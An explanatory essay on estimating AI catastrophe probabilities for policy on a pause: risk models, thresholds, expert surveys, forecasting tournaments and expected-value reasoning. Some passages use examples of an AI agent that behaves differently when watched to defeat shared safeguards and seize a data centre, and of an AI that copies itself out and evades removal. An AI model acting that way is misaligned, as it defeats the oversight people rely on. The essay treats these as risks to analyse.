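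No data connect a benchmark score to the number of successful crimes, so these links rest on judgement. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert had to make 50 estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, and give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence for each estimate. They discussed their reasons online and then revised their answers. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. A computer then drew values at random from the stated ranges many times, producing a spread of totals instead of a single figure.

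With the best AI systems of October 2025, expected damage was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios and lower in two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The language model's explanation for the lower figures was partly that AI tools of the time might hinder or mislead skilled attackers. But some of the apparent fall in risk came from the language model's ranges, which tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline and so left out the rare, very large values that pull an average up. In the one scenario that both assessed, the human experts expected much larger increases than the language model estimated, in some cases more than ten times as large.

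Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They assumed that attackers could get round an AI system's safeguards, left out any improvement in defences, and counted only economic harm. They also point out that an attack that has never happened has a baseline of zero, so multiplying the baseline by any factor still gives zero, and analysts would have to choose the number of attempts from scratch. Loss of control poses the same problem. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) designed the method in their companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, to cover loss of control too, but had tested it mainly on cyberattacks.

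The results are still useful for comparisons within a model, such as finding which step of an attack AI makes easier. A model also lets two experts whose estimates of total damage differ tenfold find out whether they disagree about the number of criminals or the damage each one does.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

To turn a risk model's output into a decision, someone has to state how much risk is too much. American aviation rules require that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray, Barrett and colleagues convert this to one catastrophe in 114,155 aircraft years. They want risk models of AI to support comparable claims. For example, if a system scores above a certain level on a benchmark, analysts could be 90% confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion. A regulator could then compare that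 estimate with a limit.

For catastrophes, a limit on the probability of severe harm is usually better than a limit on expected damage, because expected damage can be the same whether or not a catastrophe is possible. Suppose one AI service causes $100 million of damage every year, and another has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion and otherwise does no harm. Both have an expected damage of $100 million a year, so a limit on expected damage would allow both or block both. A rule that allows at most a 0.1% annual chance of damage above $1 billion would block only the second. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives the probability of exceeding a set level of harm within a set period as an example of the output that decision-makers need.

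Governments already apply a kind of limit when they decide which dangers to plan for. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) report in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks judged less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year or more than two years away. Carlsmith's original 5%, spread evenly over the 49 years to 2070, is about 1 in 1,000 a year, roughly a hundred times the minimum likelihood. The assessment would still leave the risk out if officials thought it was more than two years away.

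AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. Each threshold describes something dangerous that a model can do, and a developer that finds its model has reached the threshold must add safeguards. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) lists the main schemes: Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's High and Critical levels, and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. The safety chapter of the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly asks companies to define levels of risk by what their models can do, and allows them to add estimates of risk.

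The reasons are partly practical. Evaluators can test a model before release, whereas a risk estimate also requires guesses about how many criminals will use it and how well the police and victims will respond. Capability thresholds also reduce the need to forecast. Mengesha and colleagues compare them to tripwires, because a company can decide in advance who will act and how without predicting when the danger will arrive. They add that published thresholds differ substantially between developers and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes common thresholds for cyber risk, biological risk and the automation of AI research, since companies with looser rules can undercut more careful ones.

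A capability threshold doesn't show how much harm its safeguards prevent. OpenAI's framework counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI some credit for this definition, but notes that the company's capability thresholds have no explicit link to it. An outsider therefore cannot work out what probability of severe harm OpenAI accepts when a model stays just below a threshold.

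Many frameworks compare a new model with existing AI systems, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that this baseline can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. If each generation of models raises expected damage by 10%, each release may not seem alarming on its own, but after ten generations expected damage is 2.6 times as high.

A capability threshold is a good way for the adviser to decide when a pause should begin, but it cannot show how much safer the pause would make people. That requires comparing the risk with and without a pause, even if the estimates are rough.

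### How the multiplication goes wrong

The most common error is to treat steps as independent. Suppose three safeguards stand between an AI agent and control of a data centre, and an analyst doesn't know whether the agent can tell when people are watching it. Each safeguard has a 90% chance of failing if the agent can tell and a 10% chance if it can't. The analyst thinks the two cases are equally likely, so each safeguard considered separately has a 50% chance of failing.

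Treated as independent: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%  
Treated correctly: half of 0.9³ plus half of 0.1³ = 36.5%

The true risk is almost three times as high because the safeguards share a weakness. If the first one fails, the agent can probably tell when people are watching, so the analyst should raise the chance that the second will fail from 50% to 82%. If the second fails too, the analyst should put the chance that the third will fail at 89%. Carlsmith warned of this problem in his own chain, since people find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened and to revise their other beliefs accordingly. Real backups can share weaknesses too. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to cable insulation while checking for air leaks with a candle. The fire disabled many safety systems that were meant to back each other up.

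Dependence can also lower the risk. A damaging AI failure might frighten governments into acting, which would make the next failure less likely. Murray and colleagues partly account for dependence by asking experts how probable each step is if the previous one succeeded, and by linking the steps to benchmark scores, since a more capable AI system tends to make several steps easier.

Splitting a forecast into many steps can lower the final probability for no good reason. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%. If the analyst groups the same ten steps into five pairs and again assigns 80% to each, the answer is 33%. To be consistent, she would have to assign each pair 64%. People are reluctant to give very high probabilities, so every extra step tends to make a disaster look less likely. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking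 AI*, Carlsmith accepted the concern as legitimate but replied that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things must happen for it to come true. He also tried a version with only three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. This is only mildly reassuring, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six steps.

Leaving out paths also biases the total downward. Carlsmith acknowledged that his figure was a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, and he excluded other catastrophes altogether, such as people using AI to seize power. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland, the forecaster who wants AI research paused as soon as possible, argued that the chain encourages low estimates because it leads people to think about how to avoid a catastrophe, when they should ask how to reach a state in which one is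 extremely unlikely. In Carlsmith's chain, humanity is safe if any one of the six steps fails. But safety may require several things to all go right, and if there are three, each with an 80% chance, the chance of success is only 51%. Carlsmith restated his argument in positive terms, but he kept the same steps, so this doesn't answer Lifland.

Some paths are hard to break into steps. If people gradually come to depend on machines, there may be no moment at which anything fails. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) tests two methods that might reveal such paths. In one, analysts map who is supposed to control what and look for ways in which an instruction, or the lack of one, could become dangerous. In the other, they look for hazards that build up through ordinary variation in daily work. Neither method produces probabilities, but analysts can use them to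 add paths to their list before they start multiplying the probabilities of steps.

Omitting a path to catastrophe can reverse an adviser's recommendation. Suppose a model includes only one path, with a 5% chance that a pause would cut to 3%, so the pause looks worthwhile. The model omits a second path, which has a 4% chance. If the pause doesn't affect the second path, the omission hardly matters, because the total chance falls from 8.8% to 6.9%, almost the same improvement. But if a careless rival uses the pause to catch up, raising the second path's chance to 7%, the total rises from 8.8% to 9.8%. The adviser should therefore ask experts on both sides which paths a pause would make more likely, and include those paths in the model before anyone estimates the benefit.

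## Asking experts for probabilities

Carlsmith chose all six probabilities in his chain himself. An adviser who wants more than one person's judgement has to decide whom to ask, how to word the questions, and whether the experts should hear one another's reasons before they settle on an answer. Since 2022, researchers have asked several large groups about AI catastrophe, and typical answers range from well under 1% to more than 20%. Much of that range comes from differences in the questions and in who answered them.

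### Three ways to ask

Suppose the clinic manager wants to know how likely her generator is to fail during a power cut, and she can reach thirty engineers.

She could send all the engineers the same questionnaire. This is cheap and keeps them from influencing one another. But she won't learn who misread the question, and most of those who reply may be engineers who have seen a generator fail.

In the Delphi method, each engineer answers anonymously and gives reasons. Everyone then sees the spread of answers and the reasons, and may revise over two or three rounds. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior engineer to contradict a famous one. The rounds also clear up false disagreements, for instance if half the engineers thought "fail" included starting a minute late, but the method can't correct a mistake that all thirty share.

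In a forecasting tournament, the manager asks many questions that events will soon settle, then scores the answers and rewards accuracy. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An engineer who gives a failure a 20% chance scores 0.64 if it happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. Over many forecasts, the manager can also check the engineer's calibration, meaning whether about one in five of the events he put at 20% came true. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) notes that tournaments depend on carefully written, measurable questions, which real situations seldom supply. Even a clear question about human extinction couldn't be scored if extinction happened, because no one would be alive to score it.

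### Surveys and their wording

The best-known survey of AI researchers is by the research group AI Impacts. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) reported answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 gave a probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

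Other respondents were asked a narrower question, about the same outcome happening because people could not control advanced AI systems. Their median was 10%. The narrower event is one way for the broader one to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but an adviser who saw only one version would have come away with either 5% or 10%, depending on which it was.

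Wording had a larger effect on dates. Sarma and colleagues point out that the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. They read the second milestone as also requiring businesses to adopt the machines, which would explain some delay, but 69 years is a long time to keep paying people for work that machines do better. Even with a single definition, different ways of asking can move the date by 10 to 15 years. The previous year's survey had put the median for the first milestone at 2060. The two surveys asked similar questions, but if the wording had differed, that alone could have produced the 13-year shift.

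Results also depend on who answers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a separate survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. A single survey can't show whether learning the arguments makes people worry or whether people who already worry are more likely to learn them.

In November 2026, Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts question word for word to 241 language models from 33 developers, five times at each reasoning setting they offered. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models gave between 3.5% and 15.8%. In 88% of the answers, the model chose loss of control as the most likely cause. More expensive models gave higher figures, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive.

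Kauk doubts that the models' answers are independent, since the models probably learned from much of the same text, perhaps including the published surveys. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. If the answers aren't independent, their close agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from 241 people who had studied the matter separately. A minister who asks a chatbot how likely extinction is may get a figure near 10% without learning that human experts disagree far more than the models do.

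### A Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a three-round survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, held between September and November 2025. Of these, 214 completed all three rounds. Each expert judged only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Between rounds, they saw charts of everyone's ratings and the anonymous reasons for them.

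They did this once for a world that carries on as usual and once for a world in which companies and governments take practical, cost-effective precautions. In the first scenario, the average expert put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, the estimate was 21.5% in the first scenario and 12% in the second. Of these studies, this one comes closest to giving the adviser what they need, an estimate with and without a policy. But the researchers deliberately kept the description of the precautions short, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. Neither scenario was a pause.

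These figures look far worse than the survey's 5%, partly because an event counted as a catastrophe if it caused more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion. Hurricane Katrina cost more than that. The respondents also differed from ordinary AI researchers. They specialised in AI risk, some had nominated themselves, and each rated the dangers in their own field, where the study's researchers thought their concern might be especially high.

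After the rounds, nearly all the experts agreed that users and the public were among the groups most vulnerable to AI risks, and that developers and governments had the main responsibility. They still differed sharply on the probability of catastrophic outcomes. The researchers describe Delphi as exposing such disagreements rather than resolving them.

### Months of argument

The most ambitious attempt to bring experts together was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of *Forecasting Existential Risks*, the participants were either experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, or superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

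*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers next merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the combined teams argued again and submitted new forecasts. Nobody could wait until 2100 to pay out prizes, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts. They also paid participants for persuading others.

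The median AI expert put the probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures very close to zero. The two groups' estimates hardly converged, and even the most active participants seldom changed their minds. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary on the results, the tournament was designed to produce a consensus by combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill.

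For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute then brought together a smaller group of 22 people, chosen because they disagreed. The concerned side put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical side at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds most. Learning the answer to one of the best questions would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. The two sides' forecasts were much closer for a longer period. The sceptics put the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years, for example through a large fall in population or very low wellbeing, at 30%, and the concerned side put it at 40%. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to be about how soon the danger will arrive.

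### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Extinction forecasts have no results to check, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved by 2025. The institute published the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Across three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%. Both did worst on the Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts had given that outcome 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Treated as yes-or-no forecasts, these have Brier scores of 0.84 and 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

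The climate questions are a reason for caution about concluding that the AI experts are also more accurate about extinction. Experts expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts were also less accurate on the price of green hydrogen, which fell less than either group had predicted. In both fields the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Over all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and better scores were not associated with any particular view about long-term risks.

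Individual forecasters of either kind also failed to beat two very simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much better than the typical individual's, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. To judge the pace of AI, then, the adviser should look at recent trends before relying on any one expert.

In 2026 the institute concluded from newer benchmark results that its median expert was probably still underestimating progress substantially. Sarma and colleagues note that between 2020 and early 2026, the median date for human-level AI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from about 2070 to about 2033. A forecaster who expects to revise a date in a known direction should revise it now, so repeated moves in one direction suggest that people were slow to absorb the evidence. This is another reason to raise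 the probability of the first step in Carlsmith's chain. It is weaker evidence about the later steps, because someone can correctly predict how AI will do in a mathematics contest and still be wrong about whether people would keep control of later systems.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not act on extinction forecasts. They see only three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic, and think all three fail for AI.

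The first is inductive. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group called a reference class. Others have suggested several reference classes for AI, including the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but they argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

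The second way to estimate a probability is deductive. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a civilisation-ending asteroid strike, though nobody has ever seen one, because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases. They then use physics to work out how large an asteroid would have to be to end civilisation. There is no comparable theory for AI, because its dangers depend on what people invent and how governments act.

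The remaining option is subjective probability, which requires the listener to trust the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record cannot justify that trust here, because no record could show skill at forecasting something so rare. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would get the better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, another common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record and still overstate tiny risks by a factor of 10,000.

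They also suspect that the estimates tend to be too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so a cautious forecaster may prefer to err on the high side. Finally, they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and that a number nobody can explain is not a reason. They conclude that policymakers should ignore simple surveys of researchers, reject limits on AI development, and choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

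The argument about scores is weaker than it looks, since exaggeration of rare risks is detectable in principle. Total scores hide the second forecaster's fault because so few of the events are rare, but an evaluator can look at the 1% forecasts separately. In the imagined case, after 2,000 such forecasts, the evaluator would expect 20 events and see about 10, which is already suspicious. In practice, nobody has 2,000 settled forecasts of rare AI events, and skill at predicting floods or coups may not carry over to AI. The objection to relying on track records therefore still mostly holds for extinction.

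### Three replies

A Bayesian reply is that a decision for or against a pause implies a probability even if nobody states one. Narayanan and Kapoor make such a judgement themselves when they write that limits on AI development are likely to increase existential risk. A reader commented on their essay that uncertainty also means the risk could be high, and that policies should help in that case too.

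Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is reasonable for most laws, but it is a value judgement, and people who would bear the risk without having chosen it might place the burden on the developers. Still, the reply proves only that the adviser must make a judgement. It gives no reason to base that judgement on a survey's median.

A second reply is that forecasters can earn trust on shorter questions. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of AI milestones can be useful, because they resolve often enough to show who forecasts well, but warn that a milestone such as passing an exam may mean little for policy. To find milestones that matter for the larger risk, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and drew up 75 questions in *Conditional Trees*.

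In an invented example of such a question, an expert puts the chance of losing control of AI by 2050 at 10%. She says this would rise to 25% if, within three years, an AI system copied itself to outside computers and evaded removal for a month, and fall to 5% if none did. For these estimates to be consistent, she must put the chance of such an escape at one in four.

0.25 × 25% + 0.75 × 5% = 10%

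After three years the adviser will know whether the escape happened, and the expert has said in advance what she will then believe. If a sceptic would stay at 0.5% either way, the escape isn't what divides the sceptic and the expert, and they need a different question. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend asking how a forecast would differ under different policies, such as with and without a pause.

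The third reply is that disagreement is informative, especially when the adviser can trace its source. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. Two human coders checked the results for thirty speakers. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists contradicted each other in 82% of the argument pairs compared, against 37% on jobs. They disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes, and seldom about present facts.

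Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist who considers the risk effectively zero, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has put it at 99%, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures. The adviser can investigate the second question using records of how quickly companies contained past incidents. Podcast guests are an unusual sample, and the reasons they give in an interview may not be their actual reasons, but the finding is consistent with the small collaboration, where months of work also revealed few moral conflicts.

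### Medians, spreads and spreads that don't shrink

The median is the middle respondent's answer, which may not be the probability an expected-value calculation needs. Five experts who answered 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65% would have the same median (5%) and almost exactly the same mean (16.2%) as the AI Impacts survey. If the adviser thinks each of them is equally likely to be right, the probability to use is the mean, more than three times the median. But four-fifths of that mean comes from the person who said 65%, so the adviser should find out why that person is so worried before choosing between the two figures.

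How to combine experts' probabilities also depends on whether the experts know different things. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) borrows an example from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which ten advisers each tell President Obama that a raid on Osama bin Laden's hiding place has a 70% chance of success. Obama should put the chance at 70% if they have all read the same file, but higher than that if each has separate evidence.

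With AI, we can't even tell from the same reasoning which way to adjust. Suppose two experts with independent evidence both say 5%. If both started from 50%, each has found strong evidence against a catastrophe, and combining their evidence lowers the probability to about 0.3%. If both started from 1%, each has found evidence for a catastrophe, and combining it raises the probability to about 22%. There is no agreed starting point for an event with no precedent. But AI researchers have mostly read the same papers, so the adviser should stay close to the figure they gave and not count a thousand similar answers as separate pieces of evidence.

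The spread of experts' estimates shows how much they disagree, which is different from a margin of error. Repeating a cyber-range test narrows its confidence interval, but asking ten times as many researchers about extinction would only make the median more precise and leave their answers as far apart as before. The true probability could also lie outside the spread. The adviser can still use the spread to check whether a recommendation depends on whose estimate is used. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a pause is worthwhile if it removes at least 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk. A pause that halved the risk would meet that threshold on both the AI experts' median, where it removes 1.5 points, and the superforecasters', where it removes 0.19. A pause that cut the risk by a tenth would meet it only on the experts' median, so the adviser would have to choose between the two estimates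 only in that case.

A narrower range of estimates can also mislead. The language models agree closely, and newer ones agree even more closely, perhaps because they share more of their training data. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar convergence in future tournaments, since people rewarded for predicting one another's answers can start from the published medians. Convergence is informative when participants can name the argument or result that changed their estimates.

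The 2022 participants were paid to argue for months and had time to ask one another what they meant, so the adviser can rule out simple misunderstanding as the main cause of the spread in their estimates. They probably differed in starting assumptions that no available evidence could change, and a follow-up study traced many of their disagreements to worldviews that went well beyond AI. Averaging 3% and 0.38% would hide this, so the minister should see both figures with the reasons for each. The adviser should also be careful about recommending a pause on the grounds that it would give experts time to agree. Answering even one of the best questions that events could settle by 2030 would close only a twentieth of the gap, so one year of testing is unlikely to close much more.

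## Turning a probability into a priority

Even if every expert accepted the same probability of extinction, the question of how much people should give up to lower it would remain. Longtermists answer this question by counting the people who would never live if humanity died out.

### Bostrom's sum

Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), assumed that the Earth would stay habitable for another billion years and could support at least a billion people at a time. If each person lives for about 100 years, that allows for at least 10^16 future lives.

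1 billion people × 1 billion years = 10¹⁸ years of life  
10¹⁸ years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives

If the future could hold 10¹⁶ lives, cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is worth 10⁸ (100 million) lives in expectation. Bostrom considered the 10¹⁶ estimate conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Including them raised his estimate of future lives to at least 10⁵².

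He took the underlying idea from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because only the second also prevents all later human history.

The other half of the argument is that the risk is large. According to David Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Thorstad adds that people who give such high figures attribute most of the danger to threats like rogue AI and sophisticated bioterrorism. If the risk is that high, a policy might plausibly cut it by far more than a millionth of a percentage point.

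The sum depends on several value judgements, which Bostrom stated openly. He assumed that a life is usually a good thing, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it is lived or whether the person already exists. He called this the simplest case and said others could relax the assumptions.

Bostrom wrote that a moral case can be made for ranking the reduction of existential risk above every other global public good, and 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* proposes making survival civilisation's first priority. But an expected-value calculation that gives the value of reducing a risk doesn't show which policy would reduce it, so the adviser still has to estimate what a pause would do. Bostrom himself recommended funding research on the risks and building humanity's capacity to respond to them together.

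### The adviser's calculation

Suppose, using invented figures, that a one-year pause cuts the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. It also leads to 10 million more deaths, because cures and other benefits of AI arrive later.

| Lives at stake | Expected lives saved | Lives lost to delay | Does the pause pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion people alive now | 8 million | 10 million | No |
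| 10¹⁶ future lives | 10 trillion | 10 million | Yes |

Both rows use the same probability, so their answers differ only because of the judgement about whose lives count. To break even, the pause would have to cut the risk by 0.125 percentage points if only living people count, but by just one ten-millionth of a point if 10¹⁶ lives count. In the second case, it would hardly matter whether the tournament's AI experts or its superforecasters were right about the size of the risk.

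But the adviser could reverse the result with far fewer than 10¹⁶ lives. The pause breaks even at 10 billion, so counting 2 billion people beyond those alive now would be enough. That is about 15 years of births at today's rate. A minister who cares about her constituents' future grandchildren could therefore support the pause without being a longtermist.

With the larger count, it matters much more whether a pause lowers the risk at all. Suppose the adviser thinks there is a 60% chance that a pause would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 40% chance that it would raise the risk by the same amount, because careless rivals would catch up. The expected gain is 0.02 points, or 2 trillion future lives. If the adviser lowers the 60% to 49%, the result is an expected loss of 200 billion future lives. The larger count doesn't make the adviser any more certain of the 60%.

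The loss from delay is just as uncertain. About 170,000 people die every day (Bostrom 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*), or 62 million a year. An estimate of 10 million lives lost therefore assumes that AI would prevent about one death in six and that a pause would delay this by a whole year. Someone who expects AI to do less for medicine, or hospitals to adopt it slowly, would choose a lower figure. At 5 million, the pause has positive expected value even if the calculation counts only people alive today.

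### Counting only people alive today

Economists can justify large efforts against AI risk without giving any weight to distant generations. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the fact that US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

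Jones's main example assumes a 1% risk of extinction that comes due in ten years. Spending could remove at most half of it, and spending one whole year's output would remove half of that half. Ten years from now, an average American's remaining life will be worth about 120 years of consumption, so removing half of a 1% risk is worth 0.6 of a year's output. In Jones's model, spending is worthwhile if the following product is above 1:

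0.5 (how well spending works) × 10 (years of spending) × 0.6 (value of the removable risk) = 3

The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the starting risk were only 0.1%, the product would be 0.3 and the best amount would be zero. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with varying inputs, including risks between 0% and 2%. The average best amount was 8.1% of output, but in a third of the runs it was zero. Adding one future generation as large as today's population nearly doubled the main estimate, to 29.5%.

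Jones doesn't present any of these as the right figure, and Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, quotes him as saying he can't tell people exactly what it is. The results mostly show that a risk near 1% would justify a large effort under ordinary assumptions about the value of a life. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of output during the Covid-19 pandemic, against a death rate of about 0.3%.

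Spending money on safety differs from pausing, though, because Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI anyway, so in his model the spending delays no cures. In a talk later that year, Jones (2025) asked how large a one-time risk of human extinction people should accept for AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year. If they valued each percentage increase in income equally, however rich they were, they would accept a 33% risk. If each percentage increase mattered less to them as they grew richer, they would accept 2% or less. But if AI also halved death rates, even quite cautious people would accept about 25%. An adviser could therefore use Jones's work to argue for heavy spending on safety but would find little in it to support a pause.

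Bostrom's 2026 paper pushes this reasoning further. He considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average, and supposes that a superintelligent AI could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Building it at once would then raise average life expectancy if the chance x that it kills everyone satisfies

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 97%

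The 97% limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. An average also hides the fact that, at a risk just below 97%, everybody would almost certainly die soon.

Bostrom then assumes that safety improves over time, so waiting has a benefit. In most of his examples the best delay is under ten years, and it is usually zero when the initial risk is low. For many parameter settings he recommends moving quickly until developers can build human-level AI, then pausing briefly before they deploy it fully. On this view, the adviser should consider when to pause as well as for how long, because a year's delay now might use up political support that would be more valuable later.

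### Small probabilities of enormous gains

Many people distrust Bostrom's calculation because it seems to let tiny probabilities of huge gains outweigh everything else. Philosophers call this fanaticism and illustrate it with Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to save 10¹⁶ lives in return. You give him a one-in-a-trillion chance of telling the truth. The expected gain is 10,000 lives, so by this arithmetic you should hand over the wallet.

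In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) replies that the comparison doesn't fit AI, because experts' probabilities for disaster are "very far from tiny". He argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100.

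Price is right about the probability of catastrophe, but the adviser's calculation depends on how much a policy changes that probability. The hypothetical cut of 0.1 percentage points is 1 in 1,000, which is much larger than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging. A small research grant might change the risk by one in a billion, and the mugging objection is much stronger in that case.

Some philosophers would ignore probabilities below some limit, such as one in a million. Suppose a government could take 10,000 separate safety measures, each of which cuts the risk of extinction by one in ten million. Applied to one measure at a time, the limit would rule them all out, even though together they would cut the risk by about 0.1 percentage points, as much as the pause.

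A better reason for caution is that very small probabilities are hard to know. Bostrom argues that if an analysis puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, the chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake is probably much higher, and most of the real risk may come from that possibility. Tiny benefits are also hard to estimate. Nobody can tell a policy that lowers the risk by 10⁻⁸ from one that raises it by 10⁻⁸, so an adviser should give little weight to a recommendation that depends on the difference.

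### Later risks and the length of the future

Thorstad accepts most of the longtermists' ethics for the sake of argument and challenges the expected length of the future. In *High risk, low reward*, he lets v be the value of a century of human life and r the chance that humanity dies out in any given century. If both stay the same forever, the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

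With r at 20%, this comes to only four centuries. Removing all of this century's risk would add just one more, because the next century would still carry a 20% risk. People who think the risk is very high therefore have less reason to expect an enormous future, and Thorstad argues that their pessimism weakens the case for giving existential risk overwhelming priority.

His model changes the adviser's figures but not the decision. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 19.9% adds 0.005 of a century, which for 8 billion people living 100 years each comes to 40 million lives. That is 250,000 times smaller than the gain in Bostrom's calculation, but still more than the 10 million lives the pause would lose. A pause that cut the risk by only 0.02 points would not be justified, since it would save 8 million lives and lose 10 million.

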